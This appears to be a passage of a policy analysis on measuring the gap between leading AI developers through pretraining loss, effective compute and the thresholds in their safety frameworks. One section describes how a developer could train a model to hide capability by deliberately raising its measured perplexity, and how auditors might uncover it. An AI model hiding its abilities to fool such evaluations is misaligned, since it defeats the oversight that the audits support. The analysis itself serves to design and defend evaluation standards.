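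Anthropic's loss fell from 0.279 in June 2024 to 0.238 for its August 2026 model, a fall of 0.041, or 15 percent. At METR's fitted rates, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.115 over the same 26 months, or 13 percent of GPT-4o's loss. OpenAI improved nearly three times as much in absolute terms, while Anthropic improved slightly more in proportion. A scaling law uses the loss above the floor, and the two texts have different, unknown floors, so neither comparison is right.

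Even a reliable comparison of slopes would show only which developer is improving faster. Two curves with the same shape could belong to developers who are equally advanced or two years apart. Measuring one developer's lead over the other requires a common test.

### Converting a loss difference into effective compute

Suppose developers A and B have tested their base models on the same text, and that a baseline method follows the scaling law L(C) = L_min + a·C^(−b) on it. The compute that the baseline would need to reach a loss L is

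C = (a / (L − L_min))^(1/b)

This is the developer's effective compute in pretraining. Dividing A's figure by B's removes a and gives

lead = ((L_B − L_min) / (L_A − L_min))^(1/b)

The formula takes its floor and its exponent b from the baseline, so it uses neither developer's own scaling curve. Because b is small, the formula raises the ratio to a high power, and a small error in the ratio becomes a large error in the lead. For example, a hypothetical b of 0.1 would raise the ratio to the tenth power.

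The formula isn't suitable for the published figures because it gives an implausible result. With a floor of zero and the same exponent for both developers, Anthropic's 0.237 and OpenAI's 0.76 would mean that Anthropic had more than 100,000 times OpenAI's effective compute.

#### How much depends on the floor

Suppose B's loss is 0.90 and A's is 0.876, about the difference between o3 and GPT-4.5. If the floor is 0.5, B is 0.400 above it and A is 0.376 above it. The ratio of these distances is 1.064, and its tenth power is about 1.9, so A has a 1.9x lead in effective compute. If the floor is 0.8, the distances are 0.100 and 0.076, the ratio is 1.32, and the lead is about 16x. If effective compute grows 16x a year, the same difference in loss is a lead of less than three months with a floor of 0.5 and about a year with a floor of 0.8.

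OpenAI's newer models have losses below 0.8, so the lowest possible loss on the text must also be below 0.8. An older method might still level off at 0.8, but then it couldn't serve as a baseline for models that have gone lower.

The uncertainty shrinks considerably if somebody measures how the baseline responds to extra compute. Suppose that at a loss of 0.90, increasing the baseline's compute by 1 percent lowers its loss by 0.0004. The scaling law then ties the exponent to the floor:

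b = 0.04 / (0.90 − L_min)

A floor of 0.5 implies an exponent of 0.1, and a floor of 0.8 implies 0.4. The table shows the lead for a small and a large difference in loss, first with the exponent fixed at 0.1 and then with the exponent that the measured response implies.

| Floor | 0.90 vs 0.876, b = 0.1 | 0.90 vs 0.876, b from response | 0.90 vs 0.76, b = 0.1 | 0.90 vs 0.76, b from response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
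| 0 | 1.3x | 1.8x | 5x | 45x |
| 0.5 | 1.9x | 1.9x | 74x | 74x |
| 0.6 | 2.3x | 1.9x | 540x | 110x |
| 0.7 | 3.6x | 1.9x | 170,000x | 410x |
| 0.8 | 16x | 2.0x | undefined | undefined |

For the small difference, the measured response gives a lead of about 1.9x whatever the floor. For a larger difference, the estimated lead still depends heavily on the floor, because the formula extrapolates the baseline's curve far from where it was measured. Competing developers usually have similar models, so the unknown floor may be a smaller problem for measuring a lead than for measuring several years of progress.

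To work out how loss changes with training compute, outsiders would need baseline runs of several sizes, scored on the same text, and the compute used to train each one. OpenAI and Anthropic must have such data, because they fit scaling curves to plan their large runs, but neither published the data along with its losses. An independent group could train a published open recipe at several sizes, and would need to extrapolate only where the leading models had gone beyond the group's largest run.

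### What a common test would need

Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Alek Westover of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think a reasonable third party could make a shared dataset for all the leading companies "pretty easily" (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2 December 2026). They worry less about comparing companies than about companies gaming the measure.

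#### A hidden and varied text

The test text has to be new to every model in the comparison, because a model that saw it in training may have memorised parts of it, which lowers its loss without making it better at anything else. Ivanov used text written after the training data of all 19 models ended. The models ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and he could test them himself because their developers had released the parameters.

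This solution works only until a company trains a new model on more recent data, which may include the test text. The tester then needs a new text, and scores on it aren't comparable with the old ones unless the tester also runs the older models on it. Companies would therefore have to keep their old base models available for as long as anybody wanted a continuous curve.

A shared text can also favour the developer whose training data resembles it. For this reason, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares models on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of on loss. The paper trained combinations of model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, with up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data improved compute efficiency 12.0x over the period, and better model recipes improved it 3.7x. If data matters this much, two leading developers are likely to differ in their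 training data, which would make a single test text unfair.

Testing on many kinds of text reduces the problem. In *Paloma*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) objected that researchers usually report perplexity on one undivided body of held-out text, although it contains many kinds of language. Their benchmark measures how well a model predicts each of 546 domains of English and code. Results by domain would show whether A's lead over B is general or comes from a few areas such as Python code. Combining those results into a single figure still requires deciding how much each domain counts. In Ivanov's data, the three broad mixes agreed closely but losses on individual datasets agreed less well, so the choice of text could change which of two closely matched developers ranks higher.

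#### A rule for tokenizers

The tester can remove the effect of tokenizers by dividing the total loss over a text by the text's length in bytes, which is the same for every model. In an invented example, a file is 4,000 bytes long. Developer A's tokenizer cuts it into 1,000 tokens, and A's model has an average loss of 0.90 per token, for a total of 900. Developer B's tokenizer cuts it into 1,300 tokens, and B's model averages 0.72, for a total of 936. B's loss is 20 percent lower than A's per token but 4 percent higher per byte, at 0.234 compared with 0.225.

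The correction matters far more once the formula converts the losses into compute. With a floor of 0.125 per byte and an exponent of 0.1, A leads by 2.4x. Using the loss per token, with the equivalent floor of 0.5 for A's tokens, would put B ahead by nearly 400x. Ivanov already used a correction that makes loss independent of the tokenizer, so this part of a common test needs no new research. Davidmanheim's complaint is more about fairness, since a company that proposes a common rule in good faith shouldn't leave its rivals to explain why the rule needs adjusting.

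#### Somebody to run it

The leading companies don't release their base models, so the tester needs either access to the models or the companies' cooperation. Sending the hidden text to each company would be simple, but the text would no longer be secret, so the tester could use it only once. A tester with access to several companies could instead run the same hidden text on each company's own computers and publish only the ratio of effective compute.

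According to oaoage, Anthropic wants to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, and plans to share data with OpenAI and others. Sharing scores from each company's own tests wouldn't put the companies on one scale. If each company also ran its models on the other's held-out text, they would have two common tests almost immediately, though each company's models might do better on its own code.

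A common test would still measure only pretraining, so it needs a separate comparison of post-training beside it.

### Gaming the measure

A company that wants to look like the leader has an incentive to lower its measured loss, for instance by training on text similar to the test, while a company that faces a limit on loss has an incentive to raise it. Kaplan makes a related objection to using loss as a limit, arguing that a developer can change its measured loss through the composition of its training or the format of the evaluation.

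Larsen and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of a company that could build an extremely capable model that never outputs the letter Z. If the model gives Z a probability of exactly zero, a single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite, because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite.

A milder version would be harder to notice. Suppose one token in a thousand contains a certain unnecessary character, and the company trains its model to give each such token a probability of e^(−50). Each one adds about 50 to the total loss, so the average rises by about 0.05, which is more than two years of progress at OpenAI's rate before 2026. With a floor of 0.5 and an exponent of 0.1, a model whose true loss is 0.80 would appear to have less than a quarter of its real effective compute. Keeping the test text secret doesn't prevent this, because almost any ordinary text contains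 the character.

Larsen and colleagues therefore want technical auditors to read the training algorithms and examine the data. The auditors might also briefly train the model further to bring out abilities that the company had hidden. In the example, training on a little ordinary text would teach the model to use the character again, and its loss would drop by about 0.05.

Some cases would be difficult to judge even with full access. A company might have good reasons to train its model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in missing words, instead of predicting the next token. The model could then score worse on next-token prediction than its abilities would suggest. Larsen and colleagues also mention unusual changes to the tokenizer, and training data that raises the loss in a way that is hard to undo.

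People disagree about how serious this is. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, thinks a company could easily raise its model's perplexity while barely harming the capabilities it cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be trivial, but thinks most other plausible measures are easier to game. Larsen and colleagues expect that people would notice the most blatant cases and could improve the standard over time. They support a limit on loss with a third party to judge it, but prefer other ways of slowing development.

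A limit that works could hide one developer's lead over another. Suppose every developer agrees not to train a model with a loss below 0.70, and A and B both stop there. Their published losses would show a lead of 1. But A might since have found methods that are ten times as efficient, while B found none. Larsen and colleagues call such unused progress an overhang, and warn that a company could use it to advance very quickly if the limit were relaxed or broken. They would prefer to limit research on pretraining methods as well. If that research continued, the test would need to compare the models each developer could train next, because their existing models would all have about the same loss.

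## Do developers' own effective-compute thresholds measure the gap between them?

Developers' effective-compute thresholds don't measure the gap between them. Each threshold is a multiple, such as 4x, that compares a company's new model with its own earlier one, so two companies can cross the same threshold on the same day and still be years apart. Developers put effective compute into their safety policies years before OpenAI proposed perplexity as a shared measure, because a company can compare its own models without help from rivals.

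### Anthropic's 4x rule

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic checked whether each new model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully tested. A model qualified if its effective compute was at least 4x higher on automated tests in areas related to the main risks, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, could also order full testing at any time. A model that met none of these conditions needed no further tests.

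In full testing, Anthropic looked for dangerous abilities, such as giving significant help to someone with an undergraduate science degree who wanted to make a biological weapon. Testers used versions of the model without safety training, since refusals could hide its abilities. The company aimed to finish within about a month of a model crossing the 4x mark. If a model tested just below a danger level, the officer could limit further training to less than another 4x until stronger safeguards were ready.

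A stricter rule applied when a model needed better security than Anthropic could yet provide. In that case, the company would not train another model with "comparable or greater" capabilities, which it defined as 1x or more in effective compute. It would compare the new model with the old one during pretraining and pause the run if the new one matched it.

Anthropic had tested after every 4x increase since the policy's first edition in September 2023. That edition also called for a 6x buffer, so the tests were meant to raise an alarm while a model still needed six times more effective compute to become dangerous. A model that just avoided the alarm could grow 4x before its next test and still be 1.5x short of the danger level. Anthropic (2026) admits in its history of the policy that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, because its techniques couldn't predict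 one with confidence. It dropped the buffer in October 2024 and lengthened the post-training testing interval from three months to six. Anthropic could therefore use effective compute to decide when to test a model, but not to predict how far the model was from being dangerous.

The 4x rule can tolerate fairly large errors. The two models come from one company, often less than a year apart, so they can share a baseline and a test text, and scale-dependent gains can distort the ratio only slightly. If Anthropic underestimated a model's growth, the six-month rule would still lead to a full test, but there is no similar safeguard against a mistaken estimate of one developer's lead over another.

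### The 35x baseline and the 1,000x threshold

The same policy used effective compute to define its most serious threshold for automated AI research, a "dramatic acceleration" in progress. Anthropic would consider a model to have crossed it if the effective compute of the world's most capable model grew, or looked set to grow, as much in one year as in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. The company estimated the average by multiplying three yearly factors:

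4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35

The 4.2 is the yearly growth in training compute for frontier models, and the 2.8 is the yearly gain from better algorithms, equivalent to required compute halving every eight months. Both figures come from Epoch AI. The 3 is for post-training improvements, and Anthropic called it an informal estimate. Multiplied together, the three figures give about 35x a year, or 1,225x over two years, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000x.

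Squaring the yearly figure also squares any error in the informal estimate. If post-training contributed 1.5x a year instead of 3x, the average would be 17.6x and the threshold about 310x. If it contributed 5x, the threshold would be about 3,500x. Post-training is the least certain of the three factors, and it alone could change the threshold by more than a factor of ten.

Without post-training, the baseline is 11.8x a year. This figure suits the 4x rule better because Anthropic's definition of effective compute covers only the pretrained model. At that pace, a developer takes nearly seven months to increase its effective compute fourfold, so it would normally have reached the six-month limit first.

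### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Two other leading developers adopted the same idea with different thresholds. In its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI committed to evaluating its models whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every 6x increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The table shows how long each increase takes if effective compute grows 11.8x a year.

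| Policy | Increase that triggers tests | Time to reach it | Other trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | more than 2x | 3.4 months | a major algorithmic breakthrough |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | 4x | 6.7 months | six months of post-training work |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6x | 8.7 months | three months of fine-tuning progress |

Each company calculated its own increases with its own tests, so a 2x rule is not necessarily more cautious than a 6x rule. An improvement that one company measured as 2x might have been 4x by another's method.

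Both companies moved away from fixed multiples in 2025. OpenAI's April 2025 edition covers every frontier model the company plans to release, regardless of how much its effective compute has grown. Google DeepMind's February 2025 edition contains a looser plan to test the company's most powerful models regularly, along with any model that might show an exceptional jump in capability. OpenAI still kept a threshold for the speed of research. Its most serious level of AI self-improvement includes a model that can bring about a generation's worth of progress, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Like the 2x rule, that threshold compares OpenAI with its own past.

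### How Anthropic replaced its multiples in 2026

Until it rewrote its policy in February 2026, Anthropic had committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, explains that if one developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry.

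Version 3.4 has no equivalent of the 4x rule. Anthropic instead publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, and a separate analysis if it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed. It does not tie that phrase to a multiple of effective compute.

The threshold for automated research changed several times. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) defined it as a model that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Readers noticed that this could mean either that capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of capability improvement. Version 3.4 compares the current pace with the fastest extended progress that Anthropic has observed without significant help from AI, over at least three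 generations of models. AI's contribution to research must also plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling. If AI only sustained progress that would otherwise have slowed, the threshold would not be met. Anthropic concedes that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Effective compute still appears in a footnote example. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grew threefold a year, the baseline would be a 9x "effective scaleup", and doubling the rate of progress would mean something like 81x in a year. That is far below 1,000x mainly because the example has no factor for post-training. Adding the old 3x factor for it would give 27x a year and a threshold of 729x.

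Reaching 81x through research alone would take more than a doubling in the pace of methods progress. If training compute still grows only 3x, methods have to improve 27x in a year instead of 3x, which is three times the old pace on a logarithmic scale. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, arrives at a similar figure of 2.5 to 3 times. Because experiments need compute as well as people, Cotra reasons that researchers' work would have to speed up by roughly the square of that figure. After allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra's very uncertain estimate of the required speedup is tenfold, close to the 12x that Anthropic staff informally report.

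The public evidence on whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold comes from its internal capability index, not from effective compute. In its August Risk Report the company estimated that its progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. It was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, although it thought its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace since then. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of that report. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, and the baseline growth in effective compute is 9x a year, a factor of 1.97 corresponds to growth of 76x a year, compared with 81x for a factor of 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that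 Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, although it agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe. On 9 November Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day it disclosed in a securities filing that the company had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

Version 3.4 still appeared to be the latest edition in mid-November, when Zinner found no later policy on Anthropic's website. The company also plans to finish a separate framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

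### Two developers at the same threshold

Suppose developer A last ran full tests on a model with an effective compute of 10^26 FLOP, measured against a shared baseline, and developer B last ran them on a model with 10^25. Each now has a new model with four times the effective compute of its old one, and both truthfully announce that they have crossed the 4x threshold. A's new model is at 4 × 10^26 FLOP and B's is at 4 × 10^25, so A still leads by 10x. If B's last tested model had been at 10^23, A would lead by 1,000x, and both companies would have made the same announcements.

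In symbols, if each company's effective compute has grown by a factor K since its last full test, then

lead now = (K_A / K_B) × lead at the last tests

The thresholds concern only the K factors. When both K factors are 4, they cancel, leaving the old lead, which neither company has measured.

A series of dated announcements could at least show how fast each company is moving. Suppose company A crosses a 4x threshold every six months and company B crosses one every four months. A's effective compute then grows 16x a year and B's grows 64x, so A's 10x lead shrinks to 2.5x after a year. Someone who only counted announcements would see three from B and two from A that year, and might think B was ahead.

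Even growth rates would be hard to work out from the old rules. Anthropic tested models that were "4x or more" above the last one, so a test could follow an increase of 4x or of 15x. The six-month rule or the officer's discretion could also lead to a test when effective compute had barely changed. Since each company chooses which subjects to test, a company with good programming data might report 4x on a code-heavy mixture when it would get 2x on a rival's mixture.

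The 1x rule was closer to a measure of a lead, because it required comparing two models directly to see whether one had matched the other. If Anthropic had replaced its own older model with a rival's, the calculation would have given the lead. But Anthropic would have needed the rival model's loss on its private tests, and rivals don't supply that.

The 1,000x threshold did require a comparison between companies, because it concerned the world's most capable model. If OpenAI made the best model at the start of a year and Anthropic made the best one at the end, the year's growth would be the ratio of Anthropic's effective compute to OpenAI's a year earlier. Anthropic would have had to estimate OpenAI's figure from outside, and errors in that estimate would have made it hard to tell whether the pace had doubled. Version 3.4 largely avoids this problem by using Anthropic's own observed pace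 as the baseline, but that makes the threshold even less informative about rivals.

### Turning thresholds into a measure of the gap

Companies that already calculate their own increases in effective compute have much of what a comparison needs, including scaling curves, test texts and staff who know how to use them. To measure the gap between them, they would have to agree on a definition, use the same reference model and let an outsider check the results.

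A common definition would specify which tests to use, how much weight each subject gets, and whether the figure covers pretraining alone. The shared dataset that Larsen and colleagues proposed could supply the test text. The companies could keep their different thresholds, since one that retests after a 2x increase and another that retests after a 6x increase can still calculate the increase in the same way.

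Each company would compare its new model with the reference model instead of its own previous model. Suppose the companies choose an open model with a published recipe and an effective compute of 10^24 FLOP. If A reports that its new model is at 400x the reference and B reports 40x, A has a 10x lead, which wasn't visible when both companies announced 4x. Each company could still divide its new figure by its old one to decide when to test, so it would have to calculate only one more number.

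The companies might prefer to compare themselves with the reference only once and then multiply by their own later increases. They would disclose less, but errors would build up. Suppose each reported increase is typically wrong by a factor of 1.3, in a random direction. After four increases at each company, the estimated lead would typically be off by a factor of 1.3^√8, or about 2.1. If A consistently overstates its increases by 1.3x and B doesn't, the error reaches 2.9x. Measuring every model directly against the reference avoids this accumulation, at least until the models improve beyond the range of the reference's scaling curve. The companies would then need a newer reference, and would have to test one generation of models against both.

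Outside auditors would need access to each company's models and curves. METR had such access at Anthropic and could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but not most of the evidence behind them. Under version 3.4, reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports may not disclose details such as a model's architecture, cost or size.

A published ratio could fit within those limits. If an auditor announced that A had 10 times B's effective compute, B could multiply its own figure by 10 to get A's, but it still wouldn't know how much of A's total came from chips and how much from better methods. Anthropic might still object, since rivals and investors would learn how far ahead or behind Anthropic was.

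Anthropic's Risk Reports already have a place for this figure. If Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and justifies continuing partly by arguing that rivals pose the same risk, it has to describe what it knows about how its models compare with theirs. It has not specified a measure for that comparison. An audited ratio would be much stronger evidence than the company's own impression of its rivals, particularly since the company would be using the comparison to defend its decision to proceed.

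However, using the figure for both purposes has a drawback. A company that must run expensive tests at 4x has a reason to report 3.9x, and under a shared definition, a leader that understated its figure would also make its lead look smaller than it is. An auditor would have to check each company's calculations as well as divide the results.

### What counts as a "significant lead"

Anthropic has made one commitment that depends directly on the gap between developers. Appendix A of version 3.4 covers the case where Anthropic has developed, or will imminently develop, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic would then require a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, and would delay development and deployment as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

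The earlier policy, version 2.2, dealt with the opposite situation. Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger level, or was about to, without equivalent protections. This right depended on what the other developer's model could do, not on its effective compute.

Anthropic gives no number or unit for a significant lead and doesn't define "soon". Suppose it knew it had 4x the effective compute of its nearest rival. The rival would need 7.6 months to reach Anthropic's current level if its effective compute grew 9x a year, but only 4.7 months if it grew 35x. If "soon" meant within six months, the commitment would apply in the first case but not the second. A lead measured in points on a capability index would have the same problem.

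The phrase "highly capable" has a further problem. It refers back to the threshold for automated research, which a company can meet by doubling its own rate of progress. Suppose A's baseline is 35x a year and it now grows 500x a year, while B's baseline is 9x and it now grows 81x. Doubling the rate squares the yearly multiple, so B has doubled its rate, but A would need to reach 1,225x to do the same. B would count as highly capable and A would not, even though A is growing faster and might be far ahead. The definition works for judging whether one company's research is speeding up, but it can rank two companies in the wrong order.

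Anthropic also judges for itself whether the commitment applies, and acknowledges that it will often lack the information to be sure and will have to use its best judgment. It has a commercial reason to conclude that its lead is small, because finding a significant lead would oblige it to delay, and the requirement for "clear evidence" makes that conclusion easy to reach. In September 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's best released models were two points apart on Epoch AI's index, so Anthropic could reasonably say that it has no clear evidence of a lead. The other two commitments in the appendix, on matching competitors' safety measures, depend much less on measuring the gap.

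The events of November 2026 didn't settle how large a lead has to be. Anthropic's decision that it had met the research threshold satisfies part of the first condition, at least for the models it expects to build, but doesn't show that competitors are far behind. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. That reason applies whether or not Anthropic is ahead, and version 3.4 allows the company to take such steps in situations that Appendix A doesn't cover. Pausing releases is also narrower than delaying development, since a company can keep training models it doesn't release.

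A definition in months would make it possible to check the commitment. Anthropic could promise, for example, to delay for as long as its nearest rival was more than three months from its present level. With a 4x lead over a rival growing 16x a year, it would be six months ahead and could pause for three. If the measured lead might be wrong by a factor of 2 either way, the true lead would be between three and nine months, and the pause could last from zero to six months. Anthropic would therefore also have to decide in advance whether to act on the low end or the middle of the range.
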